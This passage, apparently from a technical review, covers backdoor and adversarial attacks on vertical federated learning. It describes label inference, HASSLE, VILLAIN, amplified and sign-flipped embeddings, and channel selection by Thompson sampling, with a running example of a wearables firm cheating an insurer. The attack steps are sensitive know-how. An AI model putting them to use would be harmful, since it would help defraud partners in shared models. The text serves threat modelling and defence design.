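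A party can also infer labels from its own embeddings, on the assumption that a well-trained bottom model places members of a class close together. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption, concluding that bottom models mainly extract features and the top model matches those features to labels. If so, embeddings reveal labels only where the party's features already separate the classes. Activity data might separate some risk ratings this way, but would hardly separate ratings that depend mostly on a blood test at the clinic.

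Zhao and colleagues also identify a timing problem. In their measurements, gradients were informative only early in training, and embeddings were useless until the bottom model had learned something. How soon the bottom model learns depends on the difficulty of a task that the malicious party may know nothing about.

### HASSLE: one known label and the number of classes

HASSLE combines a backdoor with the search for a strong false embedding. Before joint training begins, the attacker trains its bottom model on its own records with self-supervised learning, a way to learn useful features from unlabelled data. This makes the attacker's embeddings more informative, so the top model comes to rely on them more.

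Once it has inferred which customers are low-risk, the firm uses the embedding of the known low-risk customer as its starting point, h_adv. Whenever one of the identified customers appears in training, the firm sends h_adv in place of her true embedding. The insurer has labeled her low-risk, so the gradient it returns shows how to change h_adv so that the model is more likely to classify it as low-risk. The firm applies that change, rescales h_adv to the average length of ordinary embeddings and uses the new version in the next batch. Meanwhile, the insurer's model learns to associate h_adv with low risk. At inference, the firm sends the final h_adv in place of its accomplice's true embedding.

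In their main comparison, He and Chang gave every attack a correct list of samples from the target class, so the results do not include errors in label inference. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The second column is a simple baseline in which the attacker trains honestly and then sends the known sample's embedding at inference.

| Dataset | Known embedding sent at inference, two parties | HASSLE, two parties | HASSLE, four parties |
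|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.9 | 99.8 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.2 | 85.0 | 44.4 |
| ImageNette | 74.4 | 99.3 | 91.6 |
| Income (census data) | 6.1 | 100 | 100 |

The baseline deserves more attention than He and Chang give it. It used one known image, without inferring labels or interfering in training, and worked 43% to 74% of the time on the image datasets. The wearables firm could do the same with the stored embedding of one employee. The baseline failed on the census data, which are closer to what an insurer uses.

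Much of HASSLE's strength comes from self-supervised training. Without it, the success rate with two parties was 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and 48.6% on CIFAR-100. Self-supervised training also raised main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.1% to 83.2%, so the attacker's data would look unusually helpful to the insurer. When He and Chang ran the complete attack on images, including label inference, it performed poorly on every dataset if the attacker held less than 30% of the features.

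### PGAC and SGAC: labels from somewhere else

Liu and Jiang assume that the attacker has no labelled samples from the task, sees no predictions and has no access to the other parties' data. It knows that the task includes its target class, but not exactly which other classes the task includes. It gathers labelled images from another source, such as a larger hospital that treats a wider range of diseases. These images must cover every class in the task but may also cover others.

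PGAC uses this material to build a stand-in for the top model. It trains a classifier to label the outside images and a second network to distinguish them from the attacker's own training images by their embeddings. The attacker's encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable, so that what the classifier learned carries over to the attacker's own data. If the classifier assigns almost none of the attacker's images to a class, that class is probably not part of the task, and PGAC gives it less weight. The attacker also keeps the gradients that the active party sent during training and adjusts the stand-in until it produces similar ones.

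With the stand-in model, the attacker can compute what Pang and colleagues defined as a dominating input, which fixes the prediction whatever the other parties send. The attacker cannot see the other parties' data, so it simulates that data using complete images from an outside source. It exaggerates the regions that matter most for each image's class, then searches for a change to its own input that produces the target class when combined with any of these images.

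PGAC acts only at inference, but it uses gradients from training. A criminal who breaks into the wearables firm after the launch could run PGAC only if the firm had stored those gradients.

SGAC applies the same design to graphs. The samples are nodes, such as products or scientific papers, and each party holds some of the nodes' attributes and some of the links between them. The table gives success rates in per cent with two parties, first for three image datasets and then for three graph datasets. The last column is for the hijacking attack of Qiu and colleagues, which normally uses labelled data from the task itself but here had only the same outside labels.

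| Dataset | With real labels and real test data | PGAC or SGAC | Hijacking with outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 99.85 | 95.60 | 65.60 |
| ImageNet-Caltech | 97.73 | 93.83 | 68.05 |
| DomainNet | 92.85 | 89.44 | 61.89 |
| Ali-CVR | 97.83 | 85.60 | 55.18 |
| Arxiv | 91.74 | 80.83 | 52.05 |
| MAG | 94.57 | 83.55 | 58.71 |

The attacker loses only about four points on images, and 11 to 12 on graphs, when it has to replace real data with outside data. It does not need much outside data, since PGAC still succeeded 85.31% of the time on Office-31 with 20 labelled images per class. Liu and Jiang also report 85.18% for an attacker that held 1.51% of the features alongside 32 honest passive parties. This result is hard to reconcile with HASSLE's losses among only four parties.

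The outside data in these tests were quite similar to the real data. Office-31 shows the same kinds of office objects in online product pictures, photographs from a good camera and webcam images. Ali-CVR is one shopping network at different times around a sales festival, and the Arxiv domains are periods in the same citation network. An attacker with such data has labelled examples of essentially the same task. For comparable data, the wearables firm would need records of another insurer's customers, with activity data in a similar format and ratings on the same scale. None of the six datasets resembles the tables of customer records that banks and insurers use, so it is unclear whether the method would work on them.

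### VTarbel: predicted labels

The attacker in *VTarbel* knows the type of task and the number of classes. It receives the predicted label of each sample but no probabilities, has no labelled data of its own, and does not interfere with training. On one network architecture, VGG13, the attack succeeded 90.39% of the time, compared with at most 49.62% for four earlier attacks.

Predicted labels are still outputs of the joint model, though they reveal less than probabilities. The assumption that the firm sees them is realistic if the insurer routinely tells its partners how it rated each applicant. Otherwise, the firm learns only its own accomplices' results, which would be far less information than the attack requires.

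### Nine backdoor attacks on the same systems

The argument that studies assume too much also applies to their experiments. Zhao and colleagues ran nine backdoor attacks on a benchmark they built, BVBench. Each attacker had the prior knowledge the attack requires, so the results show how well the attack works once a party has that knowledge.

BVBench keeps CIFAR-10 for reference and adds five datasets in which the data divides naturally between parties: satellite images, movement readings (KUHAR), heart recordings (PTB-XL), vehicle data and tagged photographs (NUS-WIDE). It tests all attacks with the same training settings and a two-layer top model. The table gives their success rates in per cent. The chance row gives the average score of an attack with no effect, which is one divided by the number of classes.

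| | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 2 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Classes | 10 | 4 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance | 10.00 | 25.00 | 5.56 | 20.00 | 33.33 | 50.00 |
| BackSplitVFL | 88.04 | 100.00 | 72.11 | 98.84 | 87.61 | 82.04 |
| LMP | 92.04 | 69.35 | 36.36 | 58.30 | 96.19 | 99.97 |
| PMP | 49.59 | 29.84 | 42.46 | 32.89 | 90.60 | 94.30 |
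| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | 57.19 | 26.23 | 6.76 | 73.60 | 93.27 | 99.15 |
| LFBA | 26.33 | 21.08 | 7.86 | 78.37 | 95.06 | 98.36 |
| Hijacking (Qiu and colleagues) | 64.12 | 38.93 | 7.82 | 28.75 | 89.56 | 96.30 |
| BAEVFL | 68.11 | 27.52 | 5.56 | 27.85 | 33.33 | 69.95 |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 15.49 | 7.92 | 5.31 | 20.38 | 36.64 | 49.86 |
| VILLAIN | 9.99 | 15.10 | 0.04 | 26.34 | 40.87 | 55.27 |

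These scores look different when compared with chance. VILLAIN's 40.87% on Vehicle is only 7.54 points above the 33.33% that an attack would get by doing nothing, though it is four times VILLAIN's score on CIFAR-10. LMP's 99.97% on NUS-WIDE is a real success, since chance there is 50%. A score below chance, such as VILLAIN's 0.04% on KUHAR, suggests that the trigger pushed samples into the wrong class. VILLAIN also cut main-task accuracy on KUHAR from 62.93% to 12.43%, a drop that any insurer would notice.

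Seven of the nine attacks beat chance by more than ten points on CIFAR-10 and seven did on NUS-WIDE, but only three did on Satellite and three on KUHAR. This supports the claim that CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to other data. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that no attack is consistently strong across datasets. That is harder to accept, because BackSplitVFL never fell below 72% and beat chance by at least 32 points on every dataset. However, it reduced main-task accuracy on Satellite from 66.76% to 57.24%, and it failed with several target classes at once, which would be a problem for an attacker who starts with no knowledge.

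VILLAIN's fall from 98.68% in its own paper to 9.99% on CIFAR-10 should be interpreted carefully, because Bai and colleagues used a different network and training method, and BVBench's single configuration may suit some attacks better than others. A shared configuration is still the fairer test of what a passive party can expect, because the insurer makes many of these choices and the firm cannot rerun the training until its attack works.

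He and Chang's experiments show that VILLAIN's trigger works fairly well but its label inference does not. When they gave the attack correct labels, it succeeded 67.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.3% on NUS-WIDE. When it had to infer the labels itself, its precision was close to guessing. BVBench's results also suggest that label inference is the weak point, since its two best attacks, BackSplitVFL and LMP, start with several labelled samples of the target class and do not try to infer more.

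### What happens when the labels are partly wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested how label quality affects LFBA, an attack that infers labels from gradients, by replacing its inferred labels with labels whose quality they controlled. On the Vehicle dataset, where the attack normally works, lowering label quality by 20% could cut the success rate by more than 25%. On Satellite, the attack failed completely even with perfect labels. LFBA inferred labels well on Vehicle but badly on Satellite and PTB-XL.

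Good labels are therefore not enough for a backdoor to succeed, and they may not always be necessary, since LFBA still reached 78.37% on PTB-XL despite inferring labels poorly there. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work the question of why an attack would fail with perfect labels.

Whether an attack works also depends partly on chance. BAEVFL's success rate on Vehicle dropped from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. A different random seed changed the pattern. The insurer decides when training stops, so a firm that used this attack could carry it out correctly and still end up with a trigger that doesn't work.

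### What partners tell each other

The case for assuming that an attacker knows little depends on what companies disclose before they train a model together. Zhao and colleagues argue that the active party has no obligation to reveal the task, but they cite no contracts or interviews showing that active parties keep it secret.

A defender of the older attacks can reply that partners have to negotiate, and that they often share the task and some sample data when they do. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe a first stage in which the parties settle incentives, model architectures and training methods. A clinic would want to know what its patients' records are for before agreeing to take part, and European data-protection law requires organisations to specify the purposes for which they process personal data. Both sides may also want a trial on sample records to see whether the data are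 worth paying for. If those records include outcomes, the clinic has labels before training begins.

The reply is more convincing for some kinds of knowledge than for others. An insurer that recruits a wearables firm cannot easily hide that it sells insurance, so the firm can guess what the model is for. The firm may not learn the number of risk bands, which HASSLE and VTarbel require. The insurer has good reason to keep individual ratings secret, but a customer can often work out his own from what he pays, and several attacks need only one known rating.

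Signed agreements would settle part of the dispute by showing how often partners name the task and its classes, and whether trial data include outcomes. The configuration of live systems would show whether passive parties receive a separate gradient for each sample, and whether they later see predicted labels or probabilities. Payment terms are also relevant, because a partner paid according to its contribution may have a right to the scores used in the calculation. A company could also ask testers at a passive party to obtain one correct training label by any lawful means, and record how long it takes.

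If most agreements name the classes and testers find a label within days, attacks that start from one known sample are the right baseline. If active parties hide the classes and return nothing after training, a real attacker looks more like the one Zhao and colleagues describe, at least in tasks with more than two classes. An insurer can limit what an attacker learns by keeping its predictions and list of classes private, but it cannot stop a policyholder from telling the wearables firm how the insurer rated him.

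## How many parties the attacker controls

A malicious party can change only the embeddings it sends, however much it knows. A threat model therefore also has to specify α, the fraction of parties the attacker controls. For example, the proof for CoPur's feature purification assumes that α is below one half.

The value of α depends on how one counts the parties. If the wearables firm is the only attacker among the insurer, the firm and the clinic, α is 1/3. If the insurer has no features of its own, only two parties send embeddings and α is 1/2. If the clinic's laboratory and radiology department then join as separate parties, α returns to 1/3, although the firm's data haven't changed. The insurer also can't observe α. Zhao and colleagues argue that a realistic defender does not know how many attackers there are, so a defence should work without that number.

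### When one party out of ten is enough

Suppose ten parties describe each applicant, and nine of them send the same embeddings for Anna as for Ben. The two differ only in their activity data, which leads the insurer to rate Anna low-risk and Ben high-risk. When Ben applies, the wearables firm sends Anna's activity embedding, so the insurer receives ten embeddings that match Anna's genuine record. Neither purification nor any other method that uses only the embeddings would find anything to correct. Here α is 0.1, but the attack would work just as well with a thousand parties.

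Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of CoPur that the active party cannot recover the original when two records differ only in the block that the attacker corrupts.

At the other extreme, when all the parties send the same embedding, recovery works for any number of attackers below half.

Most systems lie somewhere in between, and rewriting the recovery condition shows what matters there. For two genuine records whose embeddings differ by v, let party i's share of the difference be

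w_i = ‖v_i‖ / Σ_j ‖v_j‖

If the attacker controls a particular set S of parties, purification recovers the true embedding when

Σ_{i in S} w_i < 1/2 for every pair of genuine records.

The condition does not include the number of parties. If every share is 1/M, the malicious parties' shares sum to α and the condition becomes α < 1/2. In a hypothetical example, five parties always have shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first party can defeat the guarantee alone, with α = 0.2. The other four have a combined share of only 0.4, so purification would work even if all of them were malicious (α = 0.8). A limit on the number of malicious parties can therefore be too loose or too strict, depending on which parties they are.

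### Three attackers and four attackers among ten sensors

Liu and colleagues tested how many attackers CoPur could withstand on ExtraSensory, a dataset of phone and watch readings that they divided among ten parties. Each attacker reversed the sign of its embedding and multiplied it by ten, which requires no knowledge of the model, the labels or the other parties' data.

Robust accuracy stayed very high when parties 8, 9 and 10 attacked together. These parties held the phone's state, readings of the surroundings such as light and air pressure, and the time of day. Accuracy clearly dropped when party 7, which held the audio, joined them, but it remained well above that of the other defences. A system trained on attacked embeddings deteriorated sharply once more than two parties attacked.

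The three attackers in this test held none of the motion sensors. The task was to tell whether a person was sitting, so the accelerometers and the gyroscope probably mattered more than the phone's battery level or the time of day. Three attackers with motion data might do more harm at the same α, so this result does not show that CoPur tolerates all 120 possible sets of three attackers among the ten parties.

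The dimension count supports the same conclusion, since it rules out a guarantee against every choice of three of these ten parties. CoPur's success against parties 8 to 10 suggests either that those parties contributed little to the differences between records or that a stronger attack would have succeeded.

### One attacker among many honest parties

An attacker's power need not shrink in proportion to α. The table shows the lone attacker's success rate (%) in *Is the Trigger Essential?* as the number of passive parties grew. The active party had no features of its own.

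| Passive parties, MNIST | Success | Passive parties, CINIC-10 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 1 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |
| 2 | 97.23 ± 2.67 | 2 | 94.29 ± 1.18 |
| 4 | 93.97 ± 3.97 | 4 | 91.87 ± 8.58 |
| 7 | 84.11 ± 8.12 | 8 | 77.92 ± 13.08 |
| 14 | 77.66 ± 17.78 | 16 | 75.14 ± 10.04 |
| 28 | 70.78 ± 14.20 | 32 | 54.25 ± 4.25 |

The first row is a weak test because the only passive party supplies all of the top model's input. The last row is more informative. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and CINIC-10 images 32, so an equal split by columns leaves the attacker with a single column. The success rate fell by less than a third on MNIST, where α fell from 1 to 0.036, and by almost half on CINIC-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so even 54.25% is far above chance.

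The attacker makes up for its small α by multiplying its embedding by a factor slightly larger than the number of honest parties per attacker. HASSLE instead rescales its false embedding to an ordinary length, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell by almost half when the number of parties rose from two to four. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that adding parties protects a system mainly when the active party also limits the size of embeddings.

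Zhao and colleagues also increased the number of parties from two to sixteen on BVBench's satellite images, which reduced the attacker's share of the top model's input from 50% to 6.25%. The number of parties strongly affected attack success rates, but BackSplitVFL still succeeded every time with sixteen parties.

### Attackers who cooperate

Most backdoor studies assume a single attacker. Lee and colleagues instead consider an attacker that hijacks several devices, such as drones reporting from a contested area, and connects them in a local network. By default, the attacker controls five of ten devices, so α is one half, which the worst-case view of *RVFR* and CoPur rules out.

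The hijacked devices do most of their work before joint training begins:

1. Each device sends its features to the devices it has a direct link to, and combines what it receives with its own data. A device that holds a small part of each picture may see only sky, while several together may see a truck.
2. Each device trains a variational autoencoder on the combined data. This is a network that compresses examples into short codes and can generate new examples from such codes. The attackers know the labels of a few hundred samples, less than 1% of the total, and use them to pull the codes of the target class together and push other classes away.
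3. A classifier trained on the codes lists the samples that the device is almost certain belong to the target class.
4. The device with the most links collects the lists, keeps the samples that a majority of the attackers chose, and sends the agreed list back to everyone.
5. During joint training, the attackers replace their parts of some of these samples with generated data that resemble the target class, and add the trigger. They poison 1% of all samples, or 0.5% on the hardest dataset. They either split one large pattern between them, according to which part of the picture each device holds, or each add a small pattern of their own.

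The attackers infer labels without the server's gradients. The table compares their success rate with those of two attacks that need gradients. Lee and colleagues adapted both attacks to five attackers by adding voting and split triggers. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent without a defence, then the rate when the server adds a little noise to the gradients.

| Dataset | Cooperative attack | BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | VILLAIN |
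|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.89 / 86.88 | 36.53 / 25.88 | 53.29 / 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.23 / 81.47 | 63.40 / 38.64 | 41.57 / 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.95 / 89.50 | 36.45 / 9.38 | 67.10 / 2.26 |

Attackers who controlled half the devices still needed to agree on which samples to poison for the backdoor to work reliably. Lee and colleagues tested this by letting each device act on its own list, with a small trigger of its own. The average success rate on MNIST was 0.22%, compared with 73.67% when the devices voted on a shared list. On CIFAR-10 it was 34.45% without a vote and 98.79% with one. Without an agreed list, many samples carried only part of the trigger, which made the pattern harder for the top model to learn.

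Results varied widely between runs. On Fashion-MNIST, the result without voting was 25.0 ± 50.0, which is what four runs would give if one succeeded completely and three failed. Voting raised the average to 78.61%, but the standard deviation was still 22 points.

The links between the attackers also matter. Lee and colleagues started with a line, where each device could reach only its immediate neighbours, and then added links. They measured how connected the network was by its algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the network. For five devices, this is 0.38 for a line and 5 for a network where every device is linked to every other. If the features are split into ten equal shares, a device at the end of the line sees two shares and a device in the fully linked network sees five. With the attacker's α unchanged, success tended to rise with connectivity,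 although a few links were enough on CIFAR-10.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues compared two, four and eight attackers while keeping the total trigger area fixed. Larger groups generally did better, and main-task accuracy barely changed. But larger groups also pool more features, so the improvement could come from better label inference, wider control over the top model's input, or both.

They also prove a bound on how well joint training can converge under the attack. The bound includes a term, 2Kδ(ρ), that remains no matter how long training runs. K is the number of participants including the server, ρ is the connectivity, and δ(ρ) is an upper limit on how far the attackers distort the gradients. They assume that δ grows with ρ, and support this with an informal argument and the experiment on links. The bound applies only to the main task and can't be used to predict how often the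 backdoor will work.

### Attackers who want different things

Two malicious parties may have different goals. In BVBench's test on tagged photographs, Zhao and colleagues compared one attacker with two. Two attackers with the same target class had substantially higher success rates than one. When their target classes differed, they interfered with each other and did much worse than a single attacker.

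Some of this interference is unavoidable. The photographs in BVBench have only two classes, so attackers with different targets want opposite predictions, and at most one can succeed on any given photograph. Pang and colleagues saw similar competition between inputs designed to override the other parties. This competition doesn't necessarily help the honest parties, because one of the attackers may still determine the prediction.

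Defences did little against attackers with a shared target, whose success rates stayed close to those in an undefended system. When the attackers' targets conflicted, a defence could even help one attacker by suppressing the other, an effect that averaging their success rates would hide. Zhao and colleagues observed this effect with VFLIP, the autoencoder defence of Cho and colleagues.

α = 2/5 could describe two attackers who cooperate or two who compete, so a threat model with more than one attacker has to specify whether they share a target and whether they can communicate.

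### Choosing which parties to corrupt

Yao and colleagues study an outside attacker that can read and change messages on at most C of the M channels between the parties and the server. Because it can reach only a few parties, it would want to pick the most useful ones, and it can switch channels between rounds. It sees the predicted probabilities that the server returns and can query the server up to 2,000 times per sample. It can change each number in an embedding by a limited amount, normally up to 30% of the range of the embedding's values.

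The number of possible choices is

N = M! / (C! · (M − C)!)

With 28 parties and three channels, that is 3,276. Yao and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each set of channels is one machine, and its payout is the attack success rate on a batch of samples. In each round, the attacker does the following:

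1. For every set, it draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on that set's average success so far. The distribution is wide for sets it has seldom tried, so these still have a chance.
2. It picks the set with the highest number.
3. It searches for false embeddings on those channels by adding random noise, seeing which noise brings the prediction closer to its goal, and moving in that direction.
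4. It records the success rate and updates that set's average.

This is an existing method called Thompson sampling. The refinement by Yao and colleagues saves time by dropping weak sets after a warm-up of 40 to 80 rounds. If the leading set succeeds 80% of the time on average, the attacker ignores a set whose best results have been around 30%, but keeps one that averages 50% and has sometimes reached 90%. They prove that the expected loss from wrong choices over T rounds is at most of the order

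D · log T + (N − D)

where D is the number of sets worth considering. Each hopeless set therefore costs the attacker only a constant number of tries, however long the attack goes on.

The tests used six datasets, with six to ten parties each. Success rates ranged from 38% to 99% for targeted attacks and from 41% to 99% for untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counted. On every dataset, the attack succeeded much more often with the best set of channels than with other sets that had the same α. Success also rose with the number of channels, so α is somewhat informative. But a test that corrupts one arbitrary set of parties can badly underestimate what an attacker could do with another set of the same size.

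The attacker needs many queries and failed attacks to learn this, and an active party might notice them. The attacker could skip these steps if it already knew which party mattered most. In the insurer's case, a former employee could probably tell it.

### Owners, devices and channels

The studies differ in who the attacker is, and each kind of attacker gains control of parties in a different way.

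| | Malicious owner | Compromised devices | Interceptor on the channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The wearables firm itself | Hijacked drones or sensors | Someone who alters messages on their way to the server |
| What limits the number | Other owners would have to join the plot | The number of devices with a weakness the attacker can use | The connections it can reach |
| Can it choose its parties? | No, except by recruiting partners | To some extent | Yes, and it can switch |
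| Plausible α | 1/M for an owner acting alone | From one device to all of them | From one channel to all of them |

When the parties are companies, α usually reflects how few of them there are. With two to four parties, the range Pang and colleagues consider realistic, a single dishonest owner makes α between 1/4 and 1/2. Two colluding owners in a three-party system have a majority, but they would need a shared motive, and each would risk exposure by the other.

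When the parties are devices, the assumption that an attacker controls only a minority of them depends on break-ins being independent. If ten sensors run the same software, a flaw that lets an attacker into one may let the attacker into all ten. In the ExtraSensory test, the ten parties are groups of readings from one phone and one watch, so an intruder who took over the phone would probably control most of them. A break-in would therefore be unlikely to give the attacker just three of the ten.

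An interceptor can reach a large α if all the messages pass through one point near the server. But standard message authentication lets the server reject messages altered in transit, unless the interceptor has stolen the keys. Authentication does not stop a dishonest owner, who signs its own false embeddings.

### What to measure instead of a head count

An active party could first group the parties that would all come under an attacker's control through a single decision or break-in. Two subsidiaries of one company form a group, as do all the sensors on one phone. The active party could then measure how much each group can influence the predictions.

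One simple test uses stored embeddings. The active party takes pairs of genuine records, a and b, that the model classifies differently. It replaces group S's embeddings in record a with those from record b and counts how often the prediction changes to b's class:

I(S) = the share of pairs for which f(h_S from b, all other embeddings from a) = f(all embeddings from b)

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the wearables firm can change 10% of the insurer's predictions in this way and the clinic can change 45%. Both have α = 1/3, but a dishonest clinic is a much greater threat to the insurer. The test understates the danger because an attacker can search for embeddings that work better than genuine ones. The insurer should also run such a search against the complete system, including its defences and any limit on the size of embeddings.

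If the insurer relies on purification, it can use the same stored pairs to calculate each group's share of the difference, w_S. A single pair with a share of one half or more shows that the recovery condition fails for that group. If no pair reaches one half, the condition could still fail for records outside the sample. The check takes little compute, so an operator with ten sensors could run it on all 120 sets of three and report the worst one, which is the set an attacker would pick if given the choice.

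## How large a submitted embedding may be

An attacker that controls few parties can compensate by submitting embeddings with larger values. Most research on adversarial examples assumes the attacker can't do this. Someone who alters a photograph has to keep the change small because a person may look at the picture, and pixel values have a fixed maximum.

Embeddings have no such limits. Nobody inspects the vector that the wearables firm sends, and inspecting it wouldn't reveal that it was wrong. A 32-bit floating-point number can be as large as about 3 × 10^38, and the protocol may accept any such number. In CoPur's threat model, Liu and colleagues let compromised parties change their embeddings by any amount, since the active party cannot inspect the raw data either.

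In practice, the limit on an embedding's size comes from the active party's checks. If the insurer rejects every embedding longer than 10, the firm faces a limit of 10, and if the insurer checks nothing, the firm faces no limit. Yao and colleagues let their attacker change each number by up to a fixed fraction of the embedding's range, which they describe as the tolerance of a simple anomaly detector. A small limit on each number can still allow a large change to the whole embedding. If the values run from −1 to 3 and the fraction is 30%, each number can move by 1.2, so the total change to an embedding of 64 numbers can have a Euclidean length of 9.6.

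### Trading size for numbers

A simple model shows how much an attacker gains from size. Suppose the top model adds up one number from each of M parties and decides by the sign of the total. Each honest party adds 1 to the correct side and each attacker subtracts η. The total is

(1 − α)M − αMη

and the decision flips when this is negative, which means when

η > (1 − α) / α

The right-hand side is the number of honest parties per attacker, so the left-hand side has to exceed 3 when one party in four is an attacker and 9 when one in ten is.

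Suppose the active party clips every embedding to length 1, shortening longer vectors and leaving the rest unchanged. Each attacker can then subtract at most 1, so the decision flips only if α is above one half. If the limit is c instead, attackers must make up more than 1/(1 + c) of the parties to flip the decision.

| Longest embedding allowed, relative to an honest one | Share of parties that attackers have to exceed |
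|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| No limit | 0% |

The derivation is only illustrative because a trained top model gives parties different weights. Embeddings also have a direction as well as a length, and those from honest parties do not all point the same way.

Clipping protects least when the honest parties disagree, because the decision is then closer and a value within the limit can change it. In the toy insurer example from the first section, the model accepts an applicant if h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 is above zero. The wearables firm got an applicant with h_2 = −1 and h_3 = 0.2 accepted by sending h_1 = 2. If the insurer clips each value to 1, that applicant's score is −0.8 and he stays rejected. Another applicant has h_1 = 0.5, h_2 = −0.5 and h_3 = 0.2, so his honest score is −0.3. The insurer allows h_1 = 1, so the firm can send that to raise the score to 0.2 and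 get him accepted.

The effect of a large embedding also depends on how the server combines embeddings. Some systems keep only the largest value in each position, so one party that sends huge numbers can fill every position, however many honest parties there are. Bai and colleagues tested their backdoor attack VILLAIN under five combining rules, though with a trigger of modest size that did not exploit this weakness. On CIFAR-10, none of the five rules stopped the attack, which succeeded 98.68% of the time when the server joined the embeddings, 94.55% when it added them, 94.85% when it averaged them, 91.33% when it took the maximum and 82.98% when it took the minimum.

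VILLAIN's trigger does not grow with the number of parties, and the attack succeeded less often as Bai and colleagues added parties. On CINIC-10, its success rate fell from 99.55% with two parties to 37.32% with sixteen. Label inference also became less accurate, so dilution of the trigger was not the only cause. The attack in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, which amplifies its embedding to match the number of honest parties, still succeeded about 75% of the time on CINIC-10 with sixteen parties.

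### How far amplification helps

*Is the Trigger Essential?* also contains an experiment that comes close to testing the derivation, in which the attacker multiplies a typical embedding of the target class by η. The top model combines the parties' embeddings and passes them through a fully connected layer, so a party's effect on the class scores grows roughly in proportion to the size of its embedding.

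There were three honest parties and one attacker, an honest-to-malicious ratio of 3. The success rate rose with η and mostly levelled off somewhere above this ratio. It typically fell significantly once η exceeded 6, twice the ratio.

The levelling off fits the derivation, but the fall does not, because in a contest between two sides a larger embedding never hurts the attacker. The paper gives two reasons for the fall. A defence is more likely to notice a very large embedding, and the model may switch to a wrong class the attacker did not want. The second reason applies even without a defence, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

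Suppose the honest parties' embeddings give an applicant 6 points for high risk, 1 for low and 0 for medium. The wearables firm wants the model to predict low risk. Low-risk and medium-risk customers have similar activity data, so the firm's embedding adds 2 points to low and 2.2 to medium before amplification.

| η | High | Low | Medium | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2.2 | High |
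| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6.6 | Low |
| 6 | 6 | 13 | 13.2 | Medium |

The firm gets the class it wants only if η is between 2.5 and 5. A targeted attacker may therefore have its own reason to keep the embedding moderate in size, while a saboteur who accepts any error does not.

The attacker also adds random noise to each copy so the active party does not keep receiving the same vector. Noise worked best when it averaged zero and had half the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. Noise with a higher average acted like extra amplification and made the attack less successful.

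### Reversing one's own embedding

An attacker that only wants errors can choose a large embedding without knowing anything about the model, the labels or the other parties. In the feature-flipping attack that Liu and colleagues designed to test CoPur, each malicious party sends

h_i = −a · h*_i

where h*_i is its true embedding and a is the amplification factor.

With two classes and a linear top model, reversing the sign of the whole joined embedding would probably reverse the decision. A few malicious parties can reverse only their own part, so they amplify it to outweigh the rest. A targeted attacker can also use this method if the insurer only accepts or rejects. For example, a firm that expects the insurer to reject its accomplice could flip his embedding to try to push him towards acceptance. If the bottom models end in a ReLU, genuine embeddings contain no negative numbers, so the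 insurer can block the simplest version of this attack.

Flipping is especially effective against projection, which leaves in place any part of a false change that lies along the surface of genuine embeddings. Flipping changes each malicious party's embedding by −(1 + a) · h*_i, which grows in size with a. Much of this change tends to lie along the surface because it is a multiple of the true embedding.

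For a flat surface through the origin, the effect is easy to calculate. Let s be the malicious parties' share of the squared length of the true joined embedding h*. Projection does not change the inner product with h*, because h* lies on the surface. After projection, the part of the received embedding that points along h* is therefore h* multiplied by

(1 − s) − a · s

Without an attack, this multiple is 1. It becomes negative when a exceeds (1 − s)/s, the same threshold as in the additive model but with s in place of α. If three of ten parties are malicious and all ten embeddings are equally long, s is 0.3 and the threshold is about 2.3.

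| Amplification a | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of h* after projection | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −2.3 | −5.3 |

Liu and colleagues tested these five values of a on ExtraSensory, with three of the ten parties flipping their embeddings. The robust accuracy of the defences other than CoPur, including projection, dropped significantly as a increased. CoPur, whose purification step sums distances without squaring them, did much better. The autoencoder's surface in that experiment was not flat, so the calculation explains the trend but does not predict the accuracies.

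Randomised smoothing also fails, but because its guarantee covers only changes below a certain length. Noise with a typical size of 1 can hide a change of 0.1, but a change of 100 shifts all the noisy copies (1,000 in these tests) in the same direction, so the model can assign them all to the wrong class.

Clipping would give the active party a bound, but not a very useful one, because two vectors no longer than c can differ by up to 2c. A certificate covering a change that large in one party's embedding would mean that nothing the party could send would change the decision, so the insurer could certify only applicants for whom the firm's data made no difference.

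Liu and colleagues also doubt that a defender could train a network to recover the true embedding from any corrupted one. The training examples could not cover every possible corruption, because a submitted embedding can be arbitrarily large and many different sets of parties could be malicious.

### Limits that backdoor attackers set themselves

Backdoor attackers want to stay unnoticed, so some limit the size of the embeddings they submit. Of the backdoor attacks Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only two do this in a relevant way. BackSplitVFL keeps each coordinate of a poisoned embedding, and the embedding's overall length, within the largest values found in clean embeddings. VILLAIN scales its trigger to the standard deviation of the coordinates the trigger changes.

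Limiting poisoned embeddings to the maximum length of clean ones does not hide them well. If the wearables firm sends 100 poisoned embeddings about as long as the longest of 10,000 clean ones, each is within the range of genuine data, but genuine data would contain far fewer of that length. Zhao and colleagues found that the active party could easily detect BackSplitVFL's embeddings with a limit at the 99% quantile, the value that only 1% of clean embeddings exceed.

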